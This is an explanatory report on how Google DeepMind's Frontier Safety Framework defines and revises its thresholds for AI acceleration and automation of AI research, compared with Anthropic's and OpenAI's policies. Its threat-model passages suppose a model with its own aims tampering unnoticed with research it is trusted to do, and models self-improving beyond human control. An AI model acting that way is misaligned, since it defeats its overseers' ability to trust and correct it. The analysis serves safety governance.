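# Google DeepMind's critical capability levels for machine learning research and development, 2024 to 2026

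## What the framework is and where the two research thresholds sit in it

The Frontier Safety Framework is a set of rules that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has published for detecting and managing severe risks from its most capable models, especially the Gemini family. The first version came out in May 2024 and the fourth, version 3.1, in April 2026. The rules are based on a short list of thresholds called critical capability levels. Each describes a capability that a model might develop and that would be dangerous without extra protection.

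Version 3.1 has five critical capability levels. Three cover misuse: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyber attacks, and large-scale manipulation of what people believe and do. The other two cover machine learning research and development (ML R&D), the work of making AI systems more capable. A model reaches the acceleration level when its use has made AI progress substantially faster. It reaches the automation level when it can do the whole job of a team of Google's AI researchers at about the same cost.

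### Why AI research is on the list

The danger of AI research lies in what it produces, whereas nerve agents and attacks on power grids harm people directly. A model that could propose a change to the way Gemini is trained, write the code, run the experiment, read the results and try again could be run in as many copies as Google had chips for. Anyone who stole the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) could also use it as a research staff to develop the weapons or hacking skills that Google had blocked in its own products. Inside Google, people would come to rely on the copies' work, and a model with aims of its own could tamper with it unnoticed. If progress became fast enough, regulators and safety teams would still be studying one model when a much stronger one was ready. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists all of these dangers,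 along with the chance that a country or company far ahead in automated research would gain destabilizing power over the rest.

From the start, the company's concern about machine learning research differed from its concern about weapons and hacking, where it mainly worried about what an attacker could do with the current model. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) explained that the concern for research was whether dangerous capabilities in the next models would spread, or grow too fast for anyone to manage.

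### From threat analysis to safeguards

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a critical capability level as a capability at which a model or system, without safeguards, "may pose heightened risk of severe harm". Because a level describes the model before Google adds safeguards, it does not show whether the finished product is dangerous. Version 3.1 also has lower thresholds, called tracked capability levels, for harm that is significant but not severe.

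To set a level, Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then determines the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to get there. For the cyber level, the company studied more than ten of the most damaging cyber attacks of the past 15 years and broke each into seven stages, from reconnaissance to the attackers' final aim. One or two experts on each attack estimated what each stage had cost, and Google DeepMind then estimated how much of that stage AI could foreseeably automate.

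Nobody can estimate the harm from AI research done by AI by studying past disasters, because there have been none. Google DeepMind calls these threats abstract, uncertain and novel, and does not try to calculate how much harm a given model would add. It set the two research levels by overall judgement, at points where it saw a real need for stronger safeguards. This is reasonable, but it leaves both levels with weaker support than the cyber level.

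In the same analysis, Google DeepMind explains why there are two research levels. It expects acceleration and automation to arrive together, but thinks that either could raise some of the risks without the other. For example, AI help could double the speed of a laboratory's researchers while the laboratory still needed all of them. A model could also take over one team's work without making it faster or cheaper.

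Google DeepMind uses early warning evaluations to detect when a model is getting close to a critical capability level. They test for the specific dangerous capabilities that the threat analysis picked out. The reasoning is clearest in version 1.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework*, which had a numerical timetable. The company aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines model size, amount of data, better methods and computing power, and after every three months of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). The tests had to be easy enough that a model would pass them while it was still at least a sixfold increase, or three months of fine-tuning, short of the level. A model that failed should therefore still have been below the level at the next round of tests.

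Later versions have no such timetable. In version 2.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind states only that it intends to test the most powerful models "regularly". Since version 3.0, Google runs the full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model to anyone outside the company, and repeats it if a later version of the model is materially more capable. Version 3.1 adds a lighter check, typically after each round of post-training (the training that turns a raw model into a usable one), to decide whether a full assessment is due. Google can skip the full assessment for a small release to trusted testers, but only if it would find the risk acceptable even if the model had reached a critical capability level.

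This timetable fits the research levels less well than the others because its one firm deadline is an external release, and Google's own researchers are likely to use a model that is good at AI research well before any customer does. Google DeepMind says it also runs the process on various checkpoints during development, "as appropriate".

The testers try to bring out the most that a model can do, because a weak test would understate its abilities. They give it more computing power for reasoning and scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task in steps. When the framework launched in 2024, it was far from clear that this would work. Albergotti (2024), in *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*, found the document light on technical detail about the tests and doubted that the technology to carry them out existed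 yet.

The alert threshold is the result that triggers the next step. It is slightly below the critical capability level, and a model that crosses it may reach that level before the next assessment. Version 1.0 called it a "pass" condition, although a pass was an unwelcome result. Google can also use evidence other than test scores, including, for the research levels in particular, what it knows about how much AI is speeding up its own work.

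After an alert, staff work out how close the model really is, with outside experts "as needed", and draw up a response plan. If the model turns out to be far from the level and its risks remain acceptable, the plan may consist of moving the alert threshold. Otherwise it will mostly consist of safeguards, which come in two kinds:

- Security mitigations protect the weights against theft and tampering. They matter because a thief who holds the weights can strip out whatever safeguards Google trained into the model.
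- Deployment mitigations govern the model in use. They include training it to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring what it does and limiting what it has access to.

The research levels call for the strongest security of all. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) justifies this by arguing that an uncontrolled spread of models able to speed up or automate AI development could leave society unable to adapt in time.

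Google DeepMind's framework has become less clear about who approves a response plan. In version 2.0, reproduced in AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), Google DeepMind named three internal councils as examples of bodies that would approve these plans. In version 3.1, it refers only to "the appropriate governance function". A member of the research group GovAI, reviewing that version in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, liked most of the changes but complained that the text leaves open who can block a deployment and what happens when internal teams disagree.

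### A level is a trigger, not a ban

When a model reaches a critical capability level, Google must take certain steps. The company has not promised to stay below these levels, and it can release the model if it judges that the steps have reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

In version 1.0 of the framework, Google DeepMind committed to pausing further deployment or development, or adding other protocols such as more precise tests, if a model reached the warning stage before suitable safeguards were ready. Version 2.0 weakened this to a response plan that "may involve" a hold. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), version 3.0, and its successor, version 3.1, have no such passage in their accounts of response plans. Both list conditions under which a model at a critical capability level counts as an acceptable risk.

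Under the current conditions, roughly speaking, once a model reaches one of the research levels, a governance body must find the remaining risk acceptable before Google releases the model outside the company or gives it to its own staff for especially risky work, such as automating AI research. The decision draws on a safety case, a documented argument that the safeguards are good enough. Development can continue in the meantime if Google judges that the weights are protected well enough. Reaching a level can therefore delay a release, possibly for a long time, but the way to proceed is always to improve the safeguards or the argument for them.

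The cyber domain already illustrates the first stages fairly well. Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for the cyber level in 2025, and so did Gemini 3 Pro later that year. On Google DeepMind's hacking tests, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set but none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. The company concluded that the model had reached the alert threshold but not the level itself, kept its cyber safeguards in place as a precaution, and released the model. Google DeepMind could not at first rule out that another model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its policy in such cases is to apply whatever safeguards the doubt warrants. Later analysis showed that the model had not reached the level.

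Google can also limit who gets a model. The framework lets the company consider that a small private release may carry much less risk than a public one. In September 2026, Google gave its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, a restricted release and withheld it from the general public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

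### Four versions and their names

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page lists four editions of the framework. The two research thresholds appear in all four, but Google DeepMind has renamed both twice.

| Version | Date | Acceleration level | Automation level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | Machine Learning R&D level 1 | Machine Learning R&D level 2 |
| 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | Machine Learning R&D uplift level 1 | Machine Learning R&D autonomy level 1 |
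| 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | ML R&D acceleration level 1 | ML R&D automation level 1 |
| 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | ML R&D acceleration level 1 | ML R&D automation level 1 |

The latest version of the framework, 3.1, appeared as a short addition to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), the post that had announced version 3.0. Rijo (2026) reported on 23 September, in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, that version 3.1 was still the newest edition on Google DeepMind's list more than five months after its release. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, still assesses the model against critical and tracked capability levels.

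Only version 2.0 calls the research levels "uplift" and "autonomy", and the framework uses both words elsewhere with other meanings. In version 1.0, "Autonomy level 1" was for a model able to acquire resources and keep copies of itself running on rented hardware. Google DeepMind dropped that autonomy domain in version 2.0 and used "autonomy" for both automated AI research and automated cyber attacks. In versions 3.0 and 3.1, "uplift level 1" refers to weapons or hacking. The automation level went from "level 2" to "level 1" in 2025 because each threshold got its own scale, not because Google DeepMind had come to think it less serious.

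People also confuse the two example figures for the acceleration level. Version 1.0 gives 3X, version 2.0 gives 2x, and versions 3.0 and 3.1 give none.

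## The acceleration level: from a 3X example to no number

Google DeepMind has worded the acceleration level in three ways. In version 1.0, it described a model that "could significantly accelerate AI research at a cutting-edge lab if deployed widely", for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress, which is improvement from better methods rather than more computing power. A model that could speed up other AI research groups by a comparable amount would also count.

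Version 2.0, which AGORA reproduces, covers a model that "can or has been used to accelerate AI development". AI progress has to be substantially faster as a result than in 2020-2024, for example twice as fast. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind narrowed this to a model that "has been used" in that way, with AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It kept that sentence unchanged in version 3.1.

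| | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Versions 3.0 and 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What speeds up | AI research, with algorithmic progress as the example | AI progress | AI progress |
| Example of size | 3X | 2x | None |
| Compared with | No stated rate | 2020-2024 rates | "Historical rates" |
| Must the speed-up have happened? | No: "could" | No: "can or has been used" | Yes: "has been used" |

The 3X and 2x figures are multiples of different things. The wording doesn't support the conclusion that Google DeepMind lowered the bar when it replaced 3X with 2x, or that it removed the bar when it later dropped the number.

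### What has to speed up

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less computing power they need to reach the same performance. If better methods cut that requirement to a third every year, tripling the pace would bring three years of progress in one and cut the requirement to a twenty-seventh.

AI progress is a broader quantity. Models also improve because companies buy more chips, train for longer and collect more data, and the level has counted those gains since version 2.0. The glossary added in version 3.1 has no entry for "AI progress". Version 1.0 set its testing timetable in a suitable unit, "effective compute", but did not use it for the acceleration level. The level needed such a unit by version 2.0, but the main text no longer mentioned effective compute.

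The switch matters because AI does not speed up every source of progress equally. A model can propose a new training method and write the code to test it in an afternoon, but it can do little to speed up the building of a data centre. Some arithmetic illustrates how much smaller the speed-up in total progress is than the speed-up in methods, though Google DeepMind has not explained its numbers this way.

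Suppose better methods supply a share *s* of all progress, and AI makes this part go *m* times as fast while everything else continues at the same rate. The methods then contribute *s* × *m* and the rest contributes 1 − *s*, so total progress goes 1 + *s*(*m* − 1) times as fast.

| Share of progress from methods | Total speed-up if methods go 3 times as fast | Speed-up in methods needed to double the total |
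|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 1.5 times | 5 times |
| One half | 2 times | 3 times |
| Three quarters | 2.5 times | 2.3 times |

If methods account for half of all progress, tripling their pace doubles the overall pace, so the 3X example in version 1.0 and the 2x example in version 2.0 are equally hard to reach. If methods account for three quarters, the 2x example is easier to reach than the 3X one. If they account for only a quarter, it is much harder, because methods would have to improve five times as fast. The two figures alone therefore don't show whether Google DeepMind relaxed or tightened the level in February 2025.

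The calculation also assumes that AI helps only with methods. A model that produced useful training data or designed better chips would also raise the total, and that gain would count towards the 2x of version 2.0 but not the 3X of version 1.0.

Google DeepMind also stopped specifying where the speed-up has to happen. Version 1.0 covered two settings, a leading laboratory and "other AI research groups". A model could in principle reach the level because it would transform a weaker group's work, even if it did little for Google. Later versions refer only to AI development and AI progress, without saying whose. Google says it checks for the level partly by using evidence about its own work, so in practice the question has become how much faster that work is going.

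### How much faster

Both numbers followed "e.g.", so they were examples rather than cut-offs. The word that set the standard was "significantly" in version 1.0 and "substantially" from version 2.0 onwards. The standard did not change when Google DeepMind removed the 2x.

The example still gave outsiders a rough idea of the scale Google had in mind. A 10% gain was clearly too small, and Google would have struggled to explain why a confirmed doubling did not count. Suppose Google now finds that AI has made its progress 1.5 times as fast as before. Under version 2.0, it could have pointed out that this was well short of the example. Under version 3.1, it can decide either way, including the more cautious way, and even an outsider with all of Google's data could not show that the decision was wrong. Google has since measured its own rate of progress, for Gemini 4 Argon, but the framework has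 no number to compare it with.

The lack of a number could also raise a legal question. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how companies can comply with the EU's AI Act. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, quotes the code's rule on risk thresholds in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Companies that sign the code must define tiers of risk by what a model can do, and the tiers must be "measurable".

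That rule does not require a number. Google could reasonably argue that it measures acceleration first and then judges whether the result is substantial. But it is hard to call a threshold measurable if two people can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a model has crossed it. The question matters more for Google than for its main competitors because Anthropic and OpenAI have published separate documents to meet their legal obligations, as the GovAI review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* points out, while Google DeepMind appears to use one framework for everything.

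Google DeepMind is not unusual in avoiding numbers. Of the twelve companies whose policies METR compared, only xAI and Magic relied heavily on quantitative benchmarks. Microsoft defended qualitative thresholds, arguing that they leave room to adjust while the science of risk assessment is young. This is a fair argument for weapons thresholds, because nobody knows how to express the danger as a single number. It is weaker for acceleration, which is already a number because it is a ratio of two speeds.

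### Faster than what

A speed-up has to be measured against some earlier or expected rate, and the choice of rate can determine the result. Version 1.0 did not specify one. The natural reading is that Google DeepMind meant to compare a laboratory that used the model widely with the same laboratory without it. This comparison isolates the effect of AI, but nobody can observe it directly, because the same laboratory cannot both use the model and go without it over the same period.

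In version 2.0, Google DeepMind replaced it with the rate of progress from 2020 to 2024, a baseline that anyone could in principle look up. That period is useful because most of it came before AI did much of the research itself, and because the baseline stays fixed even if progress later speeds up.

Google DeepMind's "historical rates" could still be those of 2020-2024, or they could cover the whole record of modern AI or the few years before each assessment. The last option is a rolling baseline, so it would include the recent acceleration.

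Suppose, for example, that AI help makes AI progress 25% faster each year than the year before. The rate of progress would be 1.25 times the starting rate after one year, 1.56 times after two, 1.95 times after three and 2.44 times after four, so it would pass double the starting rate soon after the third year. After ten years it would be more than nine times the starting rate. A company that compared each year only with the one before would still report the same 25% gain every year.

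If Google used a longer window and compared each year with the average of the previous four, the same steady growth would appear as a speed-up of about 1.7 times every year, which is still less than a doubling.

Nothing in the framework suggests that Google measures acceleration this way, but the current wording would allow it, unlike the wording of version 2.0.

A fixed baseline has problems too. Progress could double because a company bought far more chips or hired thousands of people, with AI contributing very little. Every version since 2.0 requires the faster progress to result from the use of the model, which should rule out such a case, but the framework contains no method for separating the causes. Old rates are also hard to compare with new ones, because today's models get nearly everything right on many of the tests that researchers used in 2020. Removing the dates from the version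 2.0 baseline solved neither problem. Both are good reasons to refine that baseline instead, for example by choosing a period without much AI help and adjusting for growth in computing power.

### From "could" to "has been"

The change of verb in the definition has the largest practical effect. Under version 1.0, a model on a locked test server could reach the acceleration level based on a forecast of what it would do if a laboratory used it widely. Under version 2.0, a model could qualify based on either a forecast or what it had already done. Since version 3.0, a model reaches the level only if somebody has used it to speed up AI development and AI progress has become substantially faster as a result.

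This makes the acceleration level an exception. Google DeepMind defines critical capability levels as levels of capability, and the other four fit that definition because they describe what a model provides, possesses or can do. The acceleration level describes something that has already happened, so a model that is below it in March can reach it by November without any change to its weights.

It also means that Google can detect the level only after a model has reached it. Suppose that Google's researchers begin using a new model in January. They spend the spring building it into their work and develop better training methods in the summer. The next model, trained with those methods, is ready in December. Only then can anyone begin to see whether progress has become faster, and one good model is not enough to establish a new rate. By that time, the first model has been speeding up research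 for a year, and the strong protection against theft that comes with the level would have been useful throughout that year.

Google's testing schedule makes this harder. The full assessment is due at a model's first outside release, when the model has had little time to build up any record. Google can reassess the model later, but it isn't required to do so just because its researchers have had the unchanged model for another six months.

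The framework has some protection against acting too late. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind wrote that it determines whether a model "has met or will meet" a level, which reintroduces a forecast at the assessment stage. Version 3.1 omits that phrase but keeps the alert thresholds. It is uncertain how much warning these give, since Google DeepMind sets them only "marginally earlier" than the levels. If an alert is based on measured acceleration, it also can't be triggered until some acceleration has occurred.

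Still, there is a good case for looking at real effects, because forecasts of acceleration are poor evidence. A test can show that a model writes code or tunes a training run faster than a person, but researchers also have to wait for computing power, for experiments to finish and for people to agree on what to try next. A model that makes one step ten times as fast may barely shorten the whole process. If Google's researchers have worked with a model every day and their progress has hardly changed, that is stronger evidence about acceleration than a high score on a coding test.

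Google DeepMind makes a related argument in a note in versions 3.0 and 3.1. When it tests whether a model can help with weapons or hacking, it has to assume that outsiders may work much harder than its own testers to draw out dangerous abilities. It does not expect this in AI research, because Google itself has every reason to get as much research out of its models as it can. What Google has achieved with a model is therefore a fair guide to what others could achieve with it.

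Testing for ability has also become harder as models have improved. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for AI research ability. But it said that this was increasingly difficult to establish with confidence, and that the assessments had become "more subjective than we would like".

These arguments support using real effects as evidence, but they do not justify ignoring all other evidence. Version 2.0 already allowed a record of acceleration to count, so removing "can" gave Google no new evidence. It removed the only way a model could reach the level before it had accelerated research.

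The best defence of the narrower wording is that it avoids false alarms. Strong security slows researchers down, and Google DeepMind says it weighs such effects on innovation when it recommends a level of security. Acting on a shaky forecast could slow research unnecessarily. But when the danger is how fast the technology advances, an alarm that comes several months late seems worse than some unnecessary security.

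The argument about effort also has a gap. A group behind Google might gain more from a Google model than Google does, because the model could supply methods the group has not yet worked out. Version 1.0 covered this case by mentioning other research groups. Under the current wording, a stolen model's value to such a group would count only after the group had used it successfully.

### Anthropic's twofold threshold

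The closest counterpart to the acceleration level is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which has been in force since 8 July. Anthropic will treat the policy's threshold for automated AI research as met if models could replace its whole research staff at a competitive cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" in the pace of AI progress.

Anthropic has kept a number for the acceleration, which is double the rate of progress in "aggregate capabilities". Progress has to be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest extended rate it has seen under that condition, over at least three generations of models. This cannot become a rolling baseline, because years in which AI did much of the research do not qualify.

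The threshold applies if the company can "observe or expect" the doubling, so it can apply before the doubling happens. It does not require proof that AI is the cause, as long as the automation of research could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity, and the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress.

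A footnote explains what doubling the rate means. If computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate fits two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

These figures happen to match the half-share case above, because computing power and algorithms contribute equally, making *s* one half. If AI made only the algorithms improve three times as fast, their yearly gain would be 3 × 3 × 3, or 27. Multiplied by the usual threefold growth in computing power, that again comes to 81. On Anthropic's example figures, its threshold and the 3X in Google DeepMind's version 1.0 therefore require the same thing, although neither company has drawn the comparison.

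Anthropic adopted this definition because readers found an earlier one unclear. According to Anthropic's changelog, version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This could mean either that AI capabilities improved twice as fast or that researchers became twice as productive. In April, the company clarified that it meant capabilities.

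This distinction matters when measuring acceleration because, as Anthropic notes in its policy, doubling what goes into research does not necessarily double what comes out. A company could truthfully report that AI had doubled its researchers' output of code and still be far below the threshold. The same caution applies to Google DeepMind's level, which also refers to AI progress, not productivity.

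### OpenAI's fivefold threshold

OpenAI covers the same danger under the name "AI self-improvement". Companies often call the full version "recursive self-improvement", which Fortune (2026) describes as using AI models to design and build more capable successors with little human intervention.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the lower one, High, when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. The High threshold doesn't specify a multiple, and it is based on the help researchers receive rather than the progress they make.

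A model can reach the upper threshold, Critical, through either a "leading indicator" or a "lagging indicator". The leading indicator is an AI agent that is better at research than human scientists. The lagging indicator is acceleration, with the model producing a generation's worth of improvement in OpenAI's models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is going from o1 to o3 in four weeks, which implies that the original step took about 20 weeks.

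OpenAI states that realised acceleration is a lagging indicator, which Google DeepMind's wording only implies. OpenAI also uses a sign that could appear earlier.

OpenAI's fivefold figure is much higher than Anthropic's twofold one, but the two lead to different responses. OpenAI would halt further development of a model at the Critical threshold until it had specified adequate safeguards, and one would expect a company to set a higher bar for stopping work than for adding protection. However, OpenAI's policy has no provision specifically for progress two or three times as fast as in 2024.

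An online post, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, criticises the fivefold threshold on three grounds:

- It comes too late. The post estimates that about three years of progress could build up before the threshold took effect. The arithmetic is easy to follow, since seven months at five times the 2024 pace would contain 35 months of progress.
- OpenAI checks itself. In the safety document for its GPT-5.5 model, self-improvement was the only tracked category with no outside evaluators.
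- Nobody can measure it. OpenAI does not define a generational improvement, explain how to compare one release with another or state how many months "several" means.

The post proposes a different trigger. OpenAI would halt when a model could succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two months, as measured by METR's method and confirmed by an independent body. This test would work before any acceleration had taken place. But it measures ability at long tasks, so the effect on the pace of research would still be a guess.

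The complaint about measurement applies more strongly to Google DeepMind than to OpenAI, which gives a multiple, a baseline year and an example of the kind of step it means. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework includes none of these.

OpenAI's text may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the *Preparedness Framework*. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing framework to a new model and linked to the April 2025 update. OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has risk tiers for cyber attacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control, but no separate tier for self-improvement.

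| | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, Critical threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| What speeds up | AI progress | Aggregate AI capabilities | Time needed for a generational improvement |
| Multiple | None | 2 times | 5 times |
| Baseline | "Historical rates" | Expected rate and fastest extended rate, both without significant AI contributions | Equivalent progress in 2024 |
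| Can it apply before the speed-up? | Not on the wording of the level | Yes, if Anthropic expects a doubling | Yes, through the separate leading indicator |

### No published reason for dropping the number

In its announcements and lists of changes, Google DeepMind has given no reason for removing the 2x. When it replaced the 3X in February 2025, it explained at length why the research levels needed strong security, but not why the example had changed. In the announcement of version 3.0, Flynn and colleagues wrote that the company had "sharpened" its definitions of the critical capability levels to identify the threats that call for the strictest governance. This remark was about all the levels. It fits the move to "has been used", which narrows the acceleration level, but it fits poorly with the replacement of a figure and a range of dates by "historical rates".

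Version 3.0 lists past versions only by title and date. Version 3.1 lists its changes, but this sentence did not change in that version. The GovAI review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* made the more general criticism that the company could better justify its chosen levels.

The most charitable guess is that Google DeepMind did not want to publish a precise figure for something it had no agreed way to measure. Nobody can check a figure such as 2x without a unit of progress. Anthropic faced the same problem in 2026, when readers questioned its own 2x figure. It kept the number and explained how to calculate it.

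## The automation level: from the whole pipeline to any research team at Google

Google DeepMind never tied the automation level to past events, so its history is simpler in that respect than the acceleration level's. A model reaches the automation level once it can do the work, even if nobody has yet used it that way.

Google DeepMind has changed how much work a model must automate to reach this level, and at what cost. In version 1.0, it described a model that could "fully automate the AI R&D pipeline" for "a fraction of human labor costs", and named hyperbolic growth in AI capabilities as a possible result. In version 2.0, it kept the full pipeline but required only "a competitive cost" compared with people who use AI tools.

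Google DeepMind dropped the pipeline from the automation level in version 3.0. A model now reaches the level if it can do all the work of "any team of researchers at Google" that tries to make AI more capable, without people and at "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs". Version 3.1 has the same wording.

| | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Versions 3.0 and 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work the model can take over | The full AI R&D pipeline | The full AI R&D pipeline | The work of "any team" of Google researchers improving AI capabilities |
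| Cost | A fraction of human labour costs | Competitive | Approximately comparable, all costs included |
| Compared with | People, with no mention of tools | People with AI tools | People, with no mention of tools |
| Hyperbolic growth | A possible result | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

### What a full pipeline would include

None of the four versions has a list of the pipeline's stages. At a laboratory like Google's, the work that leads from an idea to a finished model includes at least these:

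1. Choosing research questions and deciding how much computing power each one deserves.
2. Proposing new methods and designing experiments to test them on small models.
3. Writing and debugging the code.
4. Collecting, filtering and generating training data.
5. Running the experiments and repairing the ones that crash.
6. Interpreting the results and deciding which methods go into the next large model.
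7. Training that model, which takes months and needs constant attention.
8. Post-training it, testing it and using its faults to choose the next questions.

It is unclear whether the pipeline includes designing chips and building data centres. A model would need robots to automate all of that, so the pipeline is most sensibly read as covering only work that people do on a computer.

The word "fully" rules out a model that needs people for any of these stages. A model that wrote all the code and ran every experiment, but relied on people to judge which results mattered, would not reach the level in versions 1.0 and 2.0. Some arithmetic shows why the last human stage matters so much.

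Suppose a project takes people ten months, and AI can do nine months of that work almost instantly. People still need a month to do the rest, so the project can't go more than ten times as fast. If people do only 1% of the work, the limit is a hundred times. If they do none of it, this limit disappears and the speed of research depends only on computers.

A laboratory could therefore be far below the automation level and already be moving dangerously fast. The acceleration level exists partly for that case.

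"Fully" allows for human supervision. Even if Google had people approve every experiment, the model would still be at the level if it could have done the work without them. The model could also use tools and work with copies of itself. In a note to version 1.0, Google DeepMind counted any abilities that a model would gain from reasonably foreseeable fine-tuning and scaffolding. A thousand copies of a model, with software to divide the work among them, would count as the model.

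Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) write in *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop, that AI systems are increasingly integral to the research pipeline at leading companies, and that some observers take this as evidence that full automation is coming. This is weak evidence on its own, because a company can use a model at every stage of research without being able to hand any stage over to it entirely.

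### Hyperbolic growth

Growth is hyperbolic if it speeds up so sharply that, on paper, it reaches infinity on a definite date. Google DeepMind gave no formula for it in version 1.0, but a common one is

dA/dt = kA^(1+r)

Here *A* is the level of AI capability, *t* is time, *k* is a positive constant and *r* determines the kind of growth. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, kA^r.

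If *r* is zero, the growth rate is always *k*. This is exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same amount of time. It can be very fast, but *A* is finite on every date.

If *r* is above zero, the growth rate rises as *A* rises, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. Starting from A₀, the solution is

A(t) = A₀ / (1 − rkA₀^r t)^(1/r)

The denominator of this fraction shrinks to zero at t = 1/(rkA₀^r), when *A* becomes infinite. If *r* is below zero, each doubling takes longer than the last.

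For example, if *r* is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the following doublings take 6 months, 3 months, 6 weeks and so on. There are infinitely many doublings, but they all fit into 24 months.

| Months from the start | Exponential growth | Hyperbolic growth (*r* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 2 | 2 |
| 18 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 21 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 22.5 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 24 | 4 | Infinite |

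The two kinds of growth are hard to tell apart in the first year. The time until the infinite point also depends heavily on the size of *r*. If *r* is 0.1 and the first doubling again takes 12 months, that point is about 15 years away.

Full automation could push *r* above zero because it makes research effort depend on *A*. Suppose research effort grows in proportion to A^a, while the difficulty of each further percentage gain grows in proportion to A^b. Then *r* equals *a* − *b*. As long as people do all the research, better AI doesn't create more researchers, so *a* is zero and *r* is negative. Progress then slows unless the company keeps hiring people or buying chips. Once AI does the research, a better model means more and better researchers, so *a* becomes positive.

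It still has to be larger than *b*. Full automation therefore makes hyperbolic growth possible but does not guarantee it, so Google DeepMind was right to write "potentially".

### What could prevent it

Nothing real becomes infinite, so the equation must stop holding at some point. It matters whether that happens after a small amount of extra progress or a huge one.

Computing power is the most obvious limit. AI systems doing research need chips both to run and to carry out their experiments. If a laboratory's stock of chips stays the same, extra copies of the model eventually only lengthen the queue for experiments, and *a* in the notation above falls back towards zero. Progress then depends on how fast the company can get more chips, which better AI does little to change in the short run. Google DeepMind allows for this in every version of its framework, referring to someone with "adequate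 computational resources" when it explains why the automation level is a concern.

Training time is another limit. In the example, *A* has to double in six weeks and then in three, but training a large model takes months. Growth that fast would have to come from improvements to existing models, or from methods that make training much shorter. The difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than AI's ability to find them, which would make *b* larger than *a*. People can also decide to stop the work.

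Recent evidence from Anthropic suggests the limits are further off than many had assumed. METR investigated how much AI was speeding up the company's research and observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

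Cotra's conditional claim requires *r* to be above zero, which METR's finding does not establish. METR observed a company whose capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate. A chip shortage that hardly matters at that pace could be decisive at twenty times the earlier rate. Mowshowitz finds the evidence alarming but allows that the estimates could be wrong or that research could still run into bottlenecks.

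Google DeepMind dropped the phrase "hyperbolic growth" in version 2.0 and has not brought it back. This did not change what a model must be able to do to reach the level, because hyperbolic growth was only a possible result of reaching it. The framework still includes the concern behind the phrase. Since version 2.0, one reason it has given for protecting such a model is the danger of attackers having "rapidly improving and potentially superhuman AI systems".

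Anthropic's condition that the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration is the closest thing to a test for hyperbolic growth in current company policies. In a July 2026 note, Anthropic clarified that a constant or slowing rate of progress would not count, even if progress was dramatically faster than it would have been without advanced AI tools. In terms of the equation, Anthropic is looking for signs that *r* is above zero. It admits in the same note that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

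### One team or every team

When Google DeepMind replaced the pipeline with "any team of researchers at Google", it made the level more concrete but also ambiguous, because "any" could mean every team or just one. In "She can beat any player in the club", it means every player. In "If you can beat any player in the club, you can join", it more naturally means at least one. The automation level is worded like the first sentence, as a description of what a model can do, but Google uses it like the second, as a condition for requiring certain safeguards.

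If "any research team" means at least one team, a model reaches the level when it can replace the team whose work is easiest to automate, perhaps a group that filters training data. If it means every team, the model must also be able to replace the team whose work is hardest to automate, perhaps one looking for an entirely new kind of model.

Suppose Google has 40 such teams and builds a new model every six months, and each model can replace four more teams than the last. The first model can replace four teams, so it reaches the level on the one-team reading. The tenth model, built four and a half years later, is the first that can replace all 40, so it is the first to reach the level on the every-team reading.

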